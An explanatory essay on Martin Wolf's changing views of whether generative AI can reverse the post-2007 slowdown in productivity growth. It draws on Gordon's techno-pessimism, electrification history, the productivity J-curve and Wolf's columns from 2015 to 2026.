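# Martin Wolf on whether generative AI can revive productivity growth

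## Why did productivity growth slow, and how does Wolf explain it?

Martin Wolf, a British journalist, has been chief economics commentator of the Financial Times since 1996. For years he argued that digital technology would raise productivity less than its enthusiasts claimed. Since 2023 he has asked in his columns whether generative AI, which produces text, code, images and other content, will prove him wrong.

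Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It can rise because workers have more equipment, because they are better educated, or because firms find ways to get more out of the same people and machines. Economists try to isolate that last source with total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital and the usual measure of technical progress. Nobody observes TFP directly. Statisticians take the growth of output, subtract what they attribute to extra labour and capital, and call the remainder TFP growth. In its simplest form the sum is:

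growth of output per hour = growth of TFP + (capital's share of income × growth of capital per hour)

If capital earns a third of national income and capital per hour grows by 3% a year, the extra capital accounts for 1 percentage point of the growth in output per hour. Total factor productivity (TFP) accounts for the rest. The OECD calls this multifactor productivity and cautions that it also includes shifts of resources between firms and measurement error.

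A general-purpose technology is one that spreads across the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions, as electricity did. Economists single out these technologies because they tend to have large, long-lasting effects on productivity, according to *Is artificial intelligence making us more productive* (2026), a post on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog.

Productivity matters for living standards because output per head equals output per hour multiplied by hours worked per head. Hours can rise only until a country runs out of willing workers. After that, higher average incomes have to come from productivity. Small differences in the growth rate compound. Output per hour doubles in about 28 years at 2.5% annual growth, but takes about 140 years at 0.5%. The OECD estimates that output per hour in its major economies would have been 10–12% higher in 2024 if the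 pace before 2007 had continued.

### The record since 1950

Long-run estimates of output per hour, in constant dollars, show how far growth has fallen.

| Growth of output per hour, % a year | 1951–70 | 1971–90 | 1991–2005 | 2006–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.5 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| United Kingdom | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Germany | 5.8 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 0.7 |

Germany and Britain slowed in steps. The United States slowed, recovered in the 1990s and slowed again.

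More recent data also show the latest fall in productivity growth. The Conference Board's *Total Economy Database Summary Tables & Charts* (2025), from an American business research group, put growth in 2000–07 at 2.2% a year in the United States, 2.1% in Britain and 1.5% in Germany. In 2011–19 growth was 0.8%, 0.5% and 1.1% respectively. Output per hour fell in Britain and Germany in both 2023 and 2024, while in the United States it grew by 1.5% and then 1.8%. The ONS, Britain's statistics office, finds that average growth across the G7 countries fell from 1.9% a year in 1997–2007 to 0.9% in 2009–19, and that only Italy, already at 0.4%, did not slow.

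### Boosts that cannot be repeated

Wolf explained this record in a December 2024 column, which the Irish Times reprinted as *Dealing with the era of slow growth*. He divided the period since 1950 at 1973 and 2007 and found that growth was slower after each break. He cited Conference Board figures showing that real GDP per head rose between 1950 and 2023 by 277% in Britain, 299% in the United States, 501% in Germany and 1,220% in Japan. He argued that much of this growth came from opportunities that an economy can use only once.

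The largest opportunity was the postwar recovery. Western Europe and Japan had ruins to rebuild, and they could copy the mass-consumption economy that the United States had created over the previous half century. Trade barriers fell, and high employment and better macroeconomic policy encouraged firms to invest. Wolf thinks these countries had used up the big opportunities by the early 1970s. From the 1980s, the fast growth was in emerging Asia, above all China, which was doing what Japan and South Korea had done before.

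Other boosts lasted longer but were also temporary. Women entered paid work in large numbers. Young people stayed in education longer, many of them into university. The baby boomers reached working age, which lowered the ratio of dependants to workers. Finance also grew explosively before 2007. Wolf regards part of that growth as an illusion, because the bubble made the financial sector and the many businesses that served it look larger than they could sustainably be. He adds that the growing share of labour-intensive services in the economy also slowed productivity growth.

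Some of the factors Wolf lists affect incomes more than productivity. Rising female employment and a falling dependency ratio raise GDP per head by adding hours of work per head. When they stop, incomes grow more slowly, but they do little in themselves for output per hour. Education, catch-up and the financial bubble do affect productivity. Wolf's list therefore explains the slowdown in incomes better than the slowdown in productivity, which is the slowdown that a new technology might reverse.

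Some causes of the slowdown can still be fixed. Since the financial crisis, growth in capital per worker has slowed much more sharply in Britain than in other countries, and weak investment is not one of the used-up opportunities Wolf describes. He seems to accept this, since in the same column he calls for much higher saving in Britain and for reforms to promote competition, innovation and investment. He also names some remaining opportunities, such as catching up with the United States again and raising incomes in Britain's poorer regions.

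Wolf observes that 2007–23 was the first of his three periods in which American output per hour grew faster than that of France, Germany, Japan and Britain, but this depends on the end points. Over 2009–19, ONS figures show American output per hour growing 0.8% a year, slower than in France, Germany and Japan. The longer period includes 2020, when American output per hour jumped 4.7%, according to the Conference Board. That jump is weak evidence about technology, because it happened when hours worked fell by 6.5% and GDP by only 2.2%.

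Catch-up also cannot explain why growth in the United States roughly halved after 1970, because the United States was the country the others were copying. Wolf relies on someone else's argument to explain that slowdown.

### Gordon's thesis

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, is the leading proponent of techno-pessimism, the view that recent inventions raise living standards less than those of about 1870 to 1970 did. He made the case in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). The book's central claim is that technological progress is much slower and narrower than it was before the second world war. In the December 2024 column, Wolf called the book a masterpiece and this claim "persuasive".

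The thesis starts with the idea that some inventions matter more than others and that the great ones came in a cluster. In *Economic growth is neither inevitable or steady*, a 2016 column about the book, Wolf traced how one led to another. Oil, electricity and the internal combustion engine supplied new forms of energy. The chemical industry began, and cities got clean water and sewers. These advances led to the electric light, the telephone, the radio, the refrigerator, the washing machine, the car and the aircraft. People moved to cities and into homes connected to networks, and schooling expanded because the economy now needed literate and disciplined workers.

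Most of the basic inventions date from the late 19th century, but the growth came later, as households and firms adopted them. American output per hour rose by close to 3% a year between 1920 and 1970, more than a percentage point faster than in the three decades before or the four decades after. Education and extra capital contributed about the same amount in all three periods, but TFP grew faster in the middle one. This is why Gordon attributes the faster growth to innovation rather than to saving or schooling. A second, much weaker burst of TFP growth, which Wolf and Gordon attribute to the internet, lasted from 1994 to 2004 and faded soon afterwards.

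One reason the great inventions may not be followed by others as great is that many of them met basic needs that can be met only once, such as piping water to every home in a city. This shows that the old sources of growth are spent, but not what the next ones might be. The British economist John Kay was more hopeful. In *The limits to productivity growth are set only by the limits to human inventiveness*, he suggested that if little seems to have happened in the past 50 years, that may be because we can see how much is still to come. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey has objected more broadly that pessimism has been a poor guide to the modern world. Wolf agreed with her about the past two centuries but replied, like Gordon, that growth in that period was never steady.

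### Wolf before generative AI

Wolf had taken Gordon's side before the book came out, in his essay "Same as It Ever Was: Why the Techno-optimists Are Wrong" (Foreign Affairs, July 2015). The blog post *Evaluating the Future—and Managing It* (Let's Talk Books and Politics, 2015) quotes the essay at length. Wolf's main evidence was Gordon's data on American output per worker, which grew by 2.3% a year from 1891 to 1972 and by 1.4% from 1972 to 1996. Growth returned to the old rate between 1996 and 2004, when email and online commerce were new, then fell to 1.3% from 2004 to 2012. Wolf concluded that economic and social change had slowed.

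The optimists he had in mind were Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They replied that GDP leaves out most of the value of digital goods, according to Wolf's summary, which Afflictor's *Who Really Cares About The Internet* reproduces. Wikipedia and Skype cost users little or nothing. Nobody could buy an iPhone at any price before June 2007, so its price in effect fell from infinity to a few hundred dollars, and no price index recorded the fall.

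Wolf accepted all of these points but denied that they explained away the slowdown. He argued that official statistics had missed the value of new goods since the 19th century, and that the goods they missed then were more important. He compared Facebook and the iPad with the telephone and electric light, and judged the internet a minor gain compared with piped clean water and the flushing toilet. In the 2016 column he added that the United States had no price index for cars until 1935, decades after their invention, and that GDP has never counted the removal of horse dung from the streets or, far more important, the rise in life expectancy. If the statistics understated growth more in the earlier period than in the recent one, the true slowdown is larger than the measured one.

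This argument is a good answer to the claim that growth never slowed, but it is weaker as an explanation of the slowdown because it shifts between two meanings of importance, value to human welfare and effect on measured productivity. Auerbach (2019), in *Productivity Panics*, argues against Gordon that the two need not move together. His example is the discovery that a solution of salt, sugar and water can treat dehydration in children with diarrhoea, a great medical advance that barely registers in GDP. Similarly, the flushing toilet may matter more than the internet to anyone who lacks a toilet, but that doesn't show that it added more to output per hour.

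Szudejko (2015) summarized the essay in *Same as It Ever Was*, a digest for the CFA Institute, a body for investment professionals, and complained that the essay's conclusions rest on assumptions rather than systematic evidence. This criticism is unfair to Wolf's account of the past, which relies on Gordon's figures, but fairer to his view of the future, for which he had little evidence beyond the trend.

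Wolf wrote that digital technology had had a modest effect on the size of the economy but must have contributed to stagnant median incomes, rising inequality and long-term unemployment. He thought that who gained would depend on institutions, not the technology, and suggested that the state might take an automatic share of the income from the property it protects.

Three years later, Wolf returned to the question in a column that opens with a 1987 remark by Robert Solow, the Nobel laureate who founded modern growth theory: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The combination of visible technical advance and weak measured productivity growth is now called the Solow paradox. Wolf thought Solow's remark still held if "computer" was replaced with "technology".

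The English text in BusinessDay, a Nigerian newspaper, is undated. The Peruvian site Lampadia published a Spanish translation, *La larga espera por el resurgimiento de la productividad* (2018), which dates the original to 12 June 2018. Auerbach lists the original as "The Long Wait for a Productivity Resurgence" and dates it to 12 March. June is more likely, because Lampadia introduced the piece as commentary on current events during what seems to have been that summer's football World Cup.

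By then even Brynjolfsson accepted that the slowdown was real. Wolf's column largely responds to a paper Brynjolfsson co-wrote, later published as Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019). *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* reports that American labour productivity grew by 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004 and by 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2016, and that growth also slowed in 28 of 29 other countries. Wolf considered the same four explanations as the paper.

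**Mismeasurement.** Wolf rejected outright the idea that the slowdown was a measurement error. He found it hard to believe that measurement suddenly became more difficult in 2005, when the American slowdown began. The timing is not conclusive, since smartphones and free online services spread in those years and could have made output harder to measure. His stronger reason is that David Byrne of the Federal Reserve and Dan Sichel of Wellesley College had corrected the figures for likely errors, and the correction raised TFP growth in the technology sector, lowered it elsewhere and left it almost unchanged for the whole economy. The effects offset each other because much of what the technology sector makes is equipment for other industries. If computers improved faster than the statistics show, their makers produced more than anyone thought, but their users also had more capital to work with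 and so produced less for each unit of input.

One possible explanation is weak competition, which lets a few firms capture the gains from new technology and waste much of them defending their position. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that two of the most profitable uses of AI at the time were targeting online advertisements and automated trading, where one firm's gain is often another's loss. They also cite a widening productivity gap between leading and average firms. Wolf allowed that weak competition might be part of the explanation, but thought it would be "astonishing" if monopoly alone kept innovations from producing benefits in open economies. He gave no figures for this, and his doubt rests on what he finds plausible.

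**Lesser inventions.** Wolf restated Gordon's case. AI may well be a revolutionary general-purpose technology, he wrote, but several such technologies arrived at about the same time a century ago. He added that a given advance now takes more researchers, though rich societies can employ more of them. For the size of the slowdown, he cited the British economists Nicholas Crafts and Terence Mills, who found that trend TFP growth in the United States had fallen from just above 1.5% a year in the early 1970s to 0.9%. He raised no objection to this explanation. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors, who called this explanation "false hopes", accepted that AI had disappointed before but thought it too early to dismiss the optimists.

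Brynjolfsson and his co-authors prefer to explain the slowdown as a lull before a surge. They argue that a new general-purpose technology needs years of investment and reorganisation before it raises productivity, as electricity did in the 1920s, and that AI was only at the start of this process. Wolf did not try to refute them, and pointed out that their view fits another finding of Crafts and Mills, that past productivity growth is a poor guide to future growth. That finding undermines the argument that growth must stay low because it has been low, but it gives no reason to expect a surge.

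Wolf concluded that "the technological transformation will be slow", mainly because health, education and care, where work depends heavily on people, make up so much of the economy. But he wrote that nobody yet knew whether the change would be slow or disruptive. Given a choice between disruptive advance and no progress, he said, we must hope for the disruption, because societies like Britain's rest on an implicit promise of growth. In December 2024 he still hoped, but did not predict, that AI would raise productivity without destroying the "information ecosystems" on which people depend.

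## How optimistic has Wolf been about AI and growth since 2023?

By the time Wolf expressed that hope, he had been writing about generative AI for a year and a half. He published *The threat and promise of artificial intelligence* (2023) on 10 May 2023, just over five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The column opens with the decline of horses in Britain, which had 3.3 million in 1900, when they pulled loads and carried cavalry, and has about 75% fewer today. Wolf asked whether machines might make people obsolete in the same way, but left the question open and turned to jobs and productivity.

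Wolf reported a Goldman Sachs forecast that generative AI might raise annual growth in American labour productivity by 1.5 percentage points. He called the bank's analysis "both optimistic and sobering" and noted that the timing was uncertain. He did not say whether he believed the forecast.

### Who would lose from a boom

The sobering part was about jobs, where Wolf also drew on a historical study by the labour economist David Autor of MIT and several co-authors. They distinguish innovations that augment labour from those that automate it. Augmenting innovations make workers more useful or create tasks that need new skills, as when software lets an architect test more designs. Automating innovations do the work in people's place, as when software sorts a clerk's invoices.

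Autor and his co-authors found that most people now work in job specialities that appeared only after 1940, so past technology did not leave people without work. Before 1980 the new jobs were mostly middle-paid production and clerical jobs. Since then they have mostly been in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. They also found that innovations create new kinds of work only when they complement existing jobs. Over the past four decades automation has reduced demand for labour more strongly than before, but augmentation has not increased it any more than before.

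Wolf took this to mean that innovation had been hollowing out middle-income work. He found it all the more discouraging because productivity had grown only modestly since 1980.

Goldman Sachs expected AI to affect office, legal, architecture and engineering jobs most, and construction and maintenance least. Some of these are the professions where, according to Autor, the well-paid new work has appeared since 1980. Wolf feared "downward mobility of the middle and upper-middle classes" even if productivity rose, and added that people, unlike horses, have votes.

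This fear goes beyond the evidence. An estimate that AI could do part of a lawyer's work does not show whether law firms will employ fewer lawyers or have the same number handle more cases. In Autor's framework, the answer depends on whether AI mainly augments or automates work, and in May 2023 nobody had the data to tell.

### Hope after Davos

Wolf became more hopeful about growth after the January 2025 meeting of the World Economic Forum in Davos. There he heard interviews with Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind and a Nobel laureate in chemistry, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He wrote about the interviews in *We will have to learn to live with machines that can think* (29 January 2025).

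Hassabis said that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, had covered all 200 million proteins known to science and that more than 2 million researchers used it. By his rule of thumb, a student needs an entire PhD to find the structure of one protein, so the program had done the equivalent of a billion years of doctoral work. Wolf concluded that medicine might make 50 to 100 years of normal progress in five to ten years.

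AlphaFold has made one step in biology much easier. This does not show that medicine will advance ten times faster, because a new drug still has to pass trials and reach patients. It is even weaker evidence that output per hour will rise.

Amodei described advanced AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacentre". Wolf doubted the word "geniuses" and proposed testing whether an AI that knew all the physics up to 1906, and nothing later, could produce Einstein's general theory of relativity. But he thought the effects should be remarkable even if AI failed the test. AI could speed up the growth of knowledge and, through it, productivity growth and the spread of prosperity. He recalled his sceptical 2015 essay and wrote, "The next few years might at last prove me wrong."

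Wolf went from hoping for a boom in December to finding one plausible in January, though he still did not predict one. He cited a 2023 paper by Brynjolfsson and Gabriel Unger in which AI's effect on productivity might be modest or very large. His other evidence came from two men who run AI companies, and he offered no evidence that AI had begun to affect productivity.

He also still worried about who would gain. He thought demand might fall sharply for workers whose main asset is "trained, but largely routine, intelligence", and wealth might become so concentrated that it would result in "techno-feudalism". Medical progress could also raise the cost of healthcare, through both new treatments and longer lives. Later in 2025 the American economist Paul Krugman published a conversation with Wolf about these questions, *Talking AI With Martin Wolf*, subtitled "In which we admit to being confused".

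### The case for embracing disruption

In October 2025 Wolf discussed AI in the context of the public finances. *Reeves must get whatever growth she can* (2025) is mainly about the budget that Rachel Reeves, then Britain's chancellor, was preparing. Wolf argued that democracy depends on growth because, in a stagnant economy, more for some people means less for others, and politicians must choose between cutting services, raising taxes and letting debt explode.

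Wolf gives his bleakest productivity figures in this column. Between 2007 and 2025 output per hour grew by 0.5% a year in Britain, 0.4% in France and 0.2% in Italy. TFP fell in every G7 country except the United States. Wolf read this as support for Gordon's thesis. But much of the fall in TFP probably reflects two deep recessions, weak demand and errors in measuring capital, rather than a loss of know-how in rich countries.

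Wolf wrote that if a rapid and general surge in productivity is to happen, "it will probably come from artificial intelligence". He expected AI to destroy a great many jobs and wanted Britain to move towards Danish "flexicurity", which lets firms dismiss workers easily while the state helps those workers find new jobs. He was not relying on AI alone, and also asked for planning reform, cheaper electricity and much more investment.

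The accountant Richard Murphy attacked the column in Tax Research UK's *growth is not coming back* (2025). He thought Wolf believed that AI, other new technologies and looser labour laws might bring back postwar growth. He replied that this growth had depended on cheap energy and on ignoring environmental damage, and that productivity had stalled because economies were reaching the planet's limits.

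Murphy makes Wolf sound more confident than he was. Wolf named AI as the most likely source of a surge but didn't say how likely a surge was. Murphy also leaves out the half of flexicurity that supports people who lose their jobs. Murphy's point about limits is a serious objection to endless growth in the use of materials, but he doesn't show that shortages caused the productivity slowdown. Firms can also raise output per hour while using less energy and fewer materials.

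### Boon, bane or bubble

Wolf wrote three columns in a row about AI in June 2026. In the first, which a blog reposted as *Martin Wolf on the AI Bubble*, he asked whether AI was a boon, a bane or a bubble. A week later he summed up his answers, saying it was a bubble up to a point and certainly both a boon and a bane.

Wolf distinguished two kinds of bubble. In some, investors are right that something important is happening but cannot estimate the returns. Share prices soar and firms invest more than they can sustain. When the bubble bursts, many of them go bankrupt, but they leave useful things behind, as the railway booms of the 19th century left tracks and the dotcom boom of the 1990s left fibre-optic cable. Other bubbles never had anything of value behind them, such as the Mississippi and South Sea bubbles of the early 18th century, which ruined some investors and otherwise changed little.

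Wolf tentatively grouped AI with the railways. He found the latest models impressive, especially as agents, which carry out tasks rather than just answer questions. Anthropic's revenue was rising very fast. The share price of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, had climbed much as that of Cisco, a maker of network equipment, did before the dotcom crash. But Cisco's profits had only doubled in the two years to July 2000, while Nvidia's had soared. Wolf also mentioned an analysis from the Peterson Institute, a Washington think tank, suggesting that AI was already producing a large rise in American GDP that the official figures had missed.

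This evidence is strong enough to rule out a South Sea bubble, but it is weaker evidence that AI will raise productivity across the economy. Nvidia's profits come largely from companies building AI systems, so they reflect how much those companies are investing, not what anyone has gained from the results. Anthropic's revenue is better evidence because it comes from customers who expect to benefit, but firms also pay for experiments that fail. Wolf acknowledged that the profits and the revenue might not last.

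The comparison with railways has a weakness too. Tracks and cables stayed useful for decades after investors lost their money, whereas AI chips go out of date within years. If AI investment collapsed, the buildings, power connections and knowledge of how to make the models would survive, but much of the equipment would soon need replacing.

His use of the Peterson estimate is also a little surprising, because in 2018 he rejected the idea that unmeasured output explained the productivity slowdown. The two positions can be consistent, since official statistics may miss some of a new technology's output for a few years even if mismeasurement did not cause the earlier slowdown. But by his earlier argument, an unmeasured gain shows faster progress only if it is larger than the gains statisticians missed before.

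Wolf drew up lists of AI's boons and banes in a discussion with ChatGPT and judged both "entirely plausible". The boons included "far higher productivity", faster science and better healthcare. The banes included mass unemployment, lethal new weapons, vast concentrations of power and the loss of human control. He concluded that AI was more than an ordinary general-purpose technology and might change almost everything. He thought humanity would "pause the whole thing" if it had the sense and the ability to do so.

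### Sceptical, but in favour of preparing

In the second column, which Valor published in Portuguese as *Por que o mundo precisa regulamentar a IA* (2026), Wolf argued that governments should try to regulate AI but would very probably fail. He returned to the economy in the third, the Financial Times' *We have to manage the AI revolution*, which the Irish Times carried on 17 June.

This is his most cautious statement about the pace of change. He wrote that nobody knows how fast or how far AI will transform the economy. AI had helped developers produce many more apps, but app use had not grown in proportion. Electricity had taken a long time to raise productivity, and productivity had so far grown more slowly in the digital era than in the decades after the second world war.

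On jobs, Wolf cited a 2025 overview by the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work. It found that one in four workers worldwide has an occupation with some exposure to generative AI, but only 3.3% of employment is in the most exposed category. He remarked that this did not seem a huge disruption.

The figure is less reassuring than he makes it sound. It is a world average, and his own 2023 column reported that AI would affect more work in high-income countries than elsewhere. It also estimates how much of each occupation's work generative AI might do, which changes as AI improves. And if the figure is a good guide to AI's reach, it is bad news for growth. If everyone in the most exposed category doubled their output, and they earn average pay, total output would rise once, by roughly 3.3%. For a lasting boom, AI would have to change a much larger share of work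 or speed up invention.

Wolf contrasted the sceptics with Vinod Khosla, a technology investor who is certain that AI will do 80% of the economically valuable work in 80% of jobs, and sooner than most people believe. If those jobs are typical, that comes to 64% of all such work. Wolf wrote that scepticism about the speed and scale of AI's impact "is justified", but he agreed with Khosla about the need to prepare, arguing that uncertainty is a reason to be ready rather than complacent.

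Wolf's position is reasonable if preparing for a disruption that never comes does much less harm than meeting one unprepared, which depends on the preparations. He wanted humans to remain legally accountable for what AI does, with criminal and civil penalties for owners, managers and officials. He also wanted regulators to test new AI software before release, as they test medicines, and countries to agree on the rules. Two weeks earlier he had written that drug regulation could not be a precedent for AI, because AI is not a single class of products. He didn't explain how a testing regime would solve that problem.

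He also wanted society to share "a good part" of the extra income and wealth. Otherwise, he thought, AI could concentrate economic and political power in the hands of a few people and threaten democracy. He did not say how the sharing should work, but his 2015 suggestion that the state automatically take a share of the income from property would suit his uncertainty. The state would collect more the richer AI made its owners, so nobody would have to forecast the size of the boom.

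Wolf's scepticism in this column is mostly about how quickly AI will have large effects. He cited the ILO figure as a sign that the disruption might be small, yet a few paragraphs later he wrote that there was "a good chance that AI will in time devastate the labour market". The two statements are hard to reconcile unless he meant that the disruption might be small only in the near term.

### What changed

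Wolf's columns contain three separate judgements, and a change in one of them can look like a change in his optimism as a whole.

| Column | Can AI raise productivity a lot? | How soon? | Would the result be good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Perhaps, but several great inventions arrived together a century ago | Slowly | Better disruption than no progress |
| May 2023 | Reports a forecast of a boom | Uncertain | Fears for white-collar workers and democracy |
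| January 2025 | Plausible | Perhaps in the next few years | Growth is desirable, but the risks are large |
| October 2025 | The likeliest source of any surge | No date | Worth the lost jobs, with help for workers |
| June 2026 | Plausible | Unknown | Would pause AI if humanity could |

Wolf's estimate of what AI can do has risen. In 2015 he thought the internet was a minor gain compared with the flushing toilet, and by June 2026 he thought AI might change almost everything. He has not abandoned Gordon, whose book he again called a masterpiece in October 2025. He can consistently hold that Gordon explains the slowdown and that AI might end it.

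Wolf's view of the timing has hardly changed. He briefly allowed for a boom within a few years, but in June 2026 he pointed to long lags and weak figures, much as he had in 2018. AI had improved enormously in those eight years, but he evidently did not think this settled how quickly the economy would respond.

Wolf's view has changed most on whether he wants the transformation at all. In 2018 he preferred disruption to stagnation, and he made almost the same argument in October 2025. Eight months later he would have stopped AI if he could. Both times he was defending democracy, first against stagnation and then against the concentration of power that AI might bring.

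This leaves Wolf with a conflict that he does not resolve in his June columns. If AI is the most likely source of faster growth, slowing it down probably means more years of the stagnation that he thinks democracies cannot manage. In the column on regulation, he rejected the view that people must accept whatever technology brings because it is the source of growth. He argued that citizens have a right to decide how to manage dangerous technologies. That is a good answer to who should choose, but it leaves open how much growth they should be willing to give up.

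## Do electricity and computers show that a boom will come late?

Wolf expects AI to transform the economy slowly, mainly because electricity did. In his conversation with Krugman, recorded on 20 June 2025, he said that electricity changed everything but took about 40 years to do so, because firms had to redesign their factories and inventors had to develop the motors and appliances that used the power. He suggested that AI's effects might also be larger than many people think and take longer to arrive.

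The argument goes back to Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford. In a 1990 paper, "The Dynamo and the Computer", he used the history of electric power to explain why computers had not yet raised measured productivity. He defended the comparison in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000).

### Why electricity took 40 years

In most American factories of the early 1880s, a single steam engine or water wheel drove every machine. It turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, as Devine (1983) describes in *From Shafts to Wires*. Turning the shafts alone used a third to three-quarters of a steam engine's power. To limit these losses, owners stacked cramped floors above the engine. Machines had to stand in rows along the shafts, regardless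 of the order in which the work was done. The shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole floor.

Early users of electric power replaced the steam engine with a large motor but kept almost everything else, including the shafts and belts. In the 1890s some factories began to give each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, an arrangement engineers called group drive. This typically cut coal use by 20–25%. But energy made up at most about 3% of production costs, so the saving was less than 1% of the total.

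The large gains came from unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. Managers could place machines in the order of the work. They could build single-storey buildings with lighter roofs, run cranes overhead, and close one department for changes while the others kept working. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers that electric driving often raised output by 20–30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers.

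Those reports came from enthusiasts, but later research supports the direction of the effect, though not its size. *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) follows cotton mills in North Carolina from 1905 to 1926. Mills that electrified raised their output and productivity relative to mills that did not, and extra machinery and energy explain little of the increase in output per worker.

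If some factories gained so early, the 40-year delay must be mostly because the others were slow to follow. Thomas Edison introduced central power stations in 1881. Electric motors made up less than 0.5% of the power capacity in American factories at the end of the 1880s, about 5% in 1899, 25% in 1909 and a little over half in 1919.

Much of the delay came from cost, financing and access to power, and had little to do with learning. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, stress that replacing a working steam mill did not pay. Power from utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914. Damron found that corporations were more likely to electrify than partnerships or sole owners, probably because they could raise money more easily. Factories near a hydroelectric plant were also more likely to electrify, but only within 30 km, because the grid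 was so limited.

In the 1920s, cheap power and high investment let many firms build new plants at the same time. TFP in American manufacturing had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups. Electricity was not the only cause. Employers also had good reason to save labour, because mass immigration from Europe had ended and real industrial wages were 50–70% higher than a decade earlier. Damron cites estimates that electrification accounts for between a quarter and half of the decade's growth in manufacturing TFP.

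These details weaken the case for a 40-year wait. AI runs on computers and networks that firms already own or can rent, so few firms have to wait for a building to wear out or a power line to arrive. Firms do still have to redesign work, but that was only part of the reason for the earlier delay.

### The computer surge and its end

Computers also raised productivity late, but how late depends on the starting date. The surge came some fifty years after the invention of the solid-state transistor, according to Baily, Byrne and colleagues in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (2026). It came about 25 years after the first microprocessor, which appeared in 1971. The same problem makes the comparison useless for predicting when an AI boom will come. A forty-year wait would end in the 2000s if counted from the first chatbots, in the 1960s, and in 2062 if counted from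 the release of ChatGPT.

David thought that firms at first used personal computers much as factories had used group drive, as an addition to the old system. Office workers who wrote letters on a computer also had to deal with formats, file servers, back-ups and new software, while the organisation of the office barely changed.

The surge in American productivity that followed lasted only from about 1995 to 2004. Electricity, by contrast, started a period of fast growth that lasted into the 1970s. A late boom may therefore also be short.

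In January 2000 David saw a realistic prospect that networked hand-held devices, automated ordering and invoicing, and working from home would speed up productivity growth in older industries. All three spread, but within five years productivity growth had slowed. David had written that the history of electricity could show why it was too soon in 1990 to be disappointed with computers, but could not show that a surge had to follow.

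The comparison also suffers from selection bias. Historians compare AI with steam, electricity and computers because those technologies succeeded. They leave out inventions that attracted heavy investment but failed, so the comparison can't show how often a boom follows a long wait.

The lag between a new technology and its productivity gains seems to be getting shorter. Steam power spread from the late 18th century, but the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that its productivity gains came only after 1830. The gains from computing were faster and larger than steam's early gains. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, infers that AI will probably affect productivity sooner than earlier general-purpose technologies did, though without the spectacular growth that some enthusiasts expect. This inference is plausible, but it extrapolates from very few cases.

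### The productivity J-curve

Some of the delay may come from how productivity is measured. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology has to invest in new processes, products and skills. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson point out in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that national accounts measure much of this investment poorly because it is intangible. Measured productivity growth is therefore too low in the early years and too high later.

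Suppose a firm's 100 workers produce 100 units of output a year. The firm moves 10 of them to redesigning its work around AI. Output falls to 90 units while total hours stay the same, so measured productivity falls by 10%. But the firm has also developed a better way of working, which statisticians do not count as output. When the 10 workers return to their old jobs, the firm makes 110 units. Measured productivity then rises by 22%, although it is only 10% higher than at the start.

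In an earlier version of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) estimated how much such investment had distorted American TFP. Their corrected level was 11.3% above the official one at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The correction therefore adds about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth between those dates. Growth in output per hour had slowed by about 1.5 percentage points, so the J-curve can account for only a small part of the slowdown, and even less if the correction also raises growth before 2004. These estimates are consistent with Wolf's 2018 view that mismeasurement did not cause the slowdown.

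The J-curve is hard to confirm while it is happening, because measured productivity is weak both at the bottom of the curve and when a technology is a disappointment. Firms that adopted AI early are better evidence. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites US Census Bureau data showing that most early users of industrial AI suffered disruption to production at first and improved later. This is encouraging for factories, but it may not apply to the office work for which people mostly use generative AI.

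### Krugman's objection and Wolf's reply

Krugman told Wolf that in principle he should share David's view, but he thought something different was happening with AI. Factories were slow to adopt electricity because they had to change so much before they could use it well. With AI, he saw a "rush to implement" before anyone had proved it was useful. He complained that search engines had become worse because companies were so eager to add AI to them, and he recalled the years when firms put "blockchain" in their names to look modern.

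Wolf replied that electricity had meant changing every factory, and that computers had also required deep reorganisation. He allowed that this might happen with AI too. But he said AI is cheap for its users and seems able to answer the sorts of questions people used to put to law clerks or mid-level consultants, so people simply ask it. He also thought most businesses did not really know what to do with AI or how far to trust it.

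The reply weakens his comparison with electricity. If AI needs less reorganisation, the lag should be much shorter than 40 years, and each further year without a boom is stronger evidence that there won't be one. Easy adoption can also mean small gains. A lawyer who asks a chatbot instead of a clerk is like the mill owner who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts. Wolf's suggestion that the effects will be large and late still depends on firms redesigning their work, however cheap AI is.

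David's work helps explain why wide use may not yet mean fast growth. Productivity growth depends on how many producers switch to better methods each year, not on how many have ever tried them. He showed that a cost-saving technology adds most to TFP growth only after more than half of production uses it, and he linked the surge of the 1920s to the spread of unit drive rather than of electricity as such. Half of American workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, but only 13% used it daily, according to a Gallup survey that Baily and colleagues cite. AI is therefore still far from the halfway mark, unless having tried it counts as adoption.

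Unlike the electric motor, AI can help with the reorganisation. A firm can use it to write software that connects its departments, for example, or to draft new procedures. This is a good reason to expect a shorter wait than in the 1920s, even if most of the gains come from redesign.

### The weight of labour-intensive services

Even a fast technology may do little for the economy if it affects only a small part of it. This is why Wolf has stressed, since at least 2018, how much of the economy is health, education and care.

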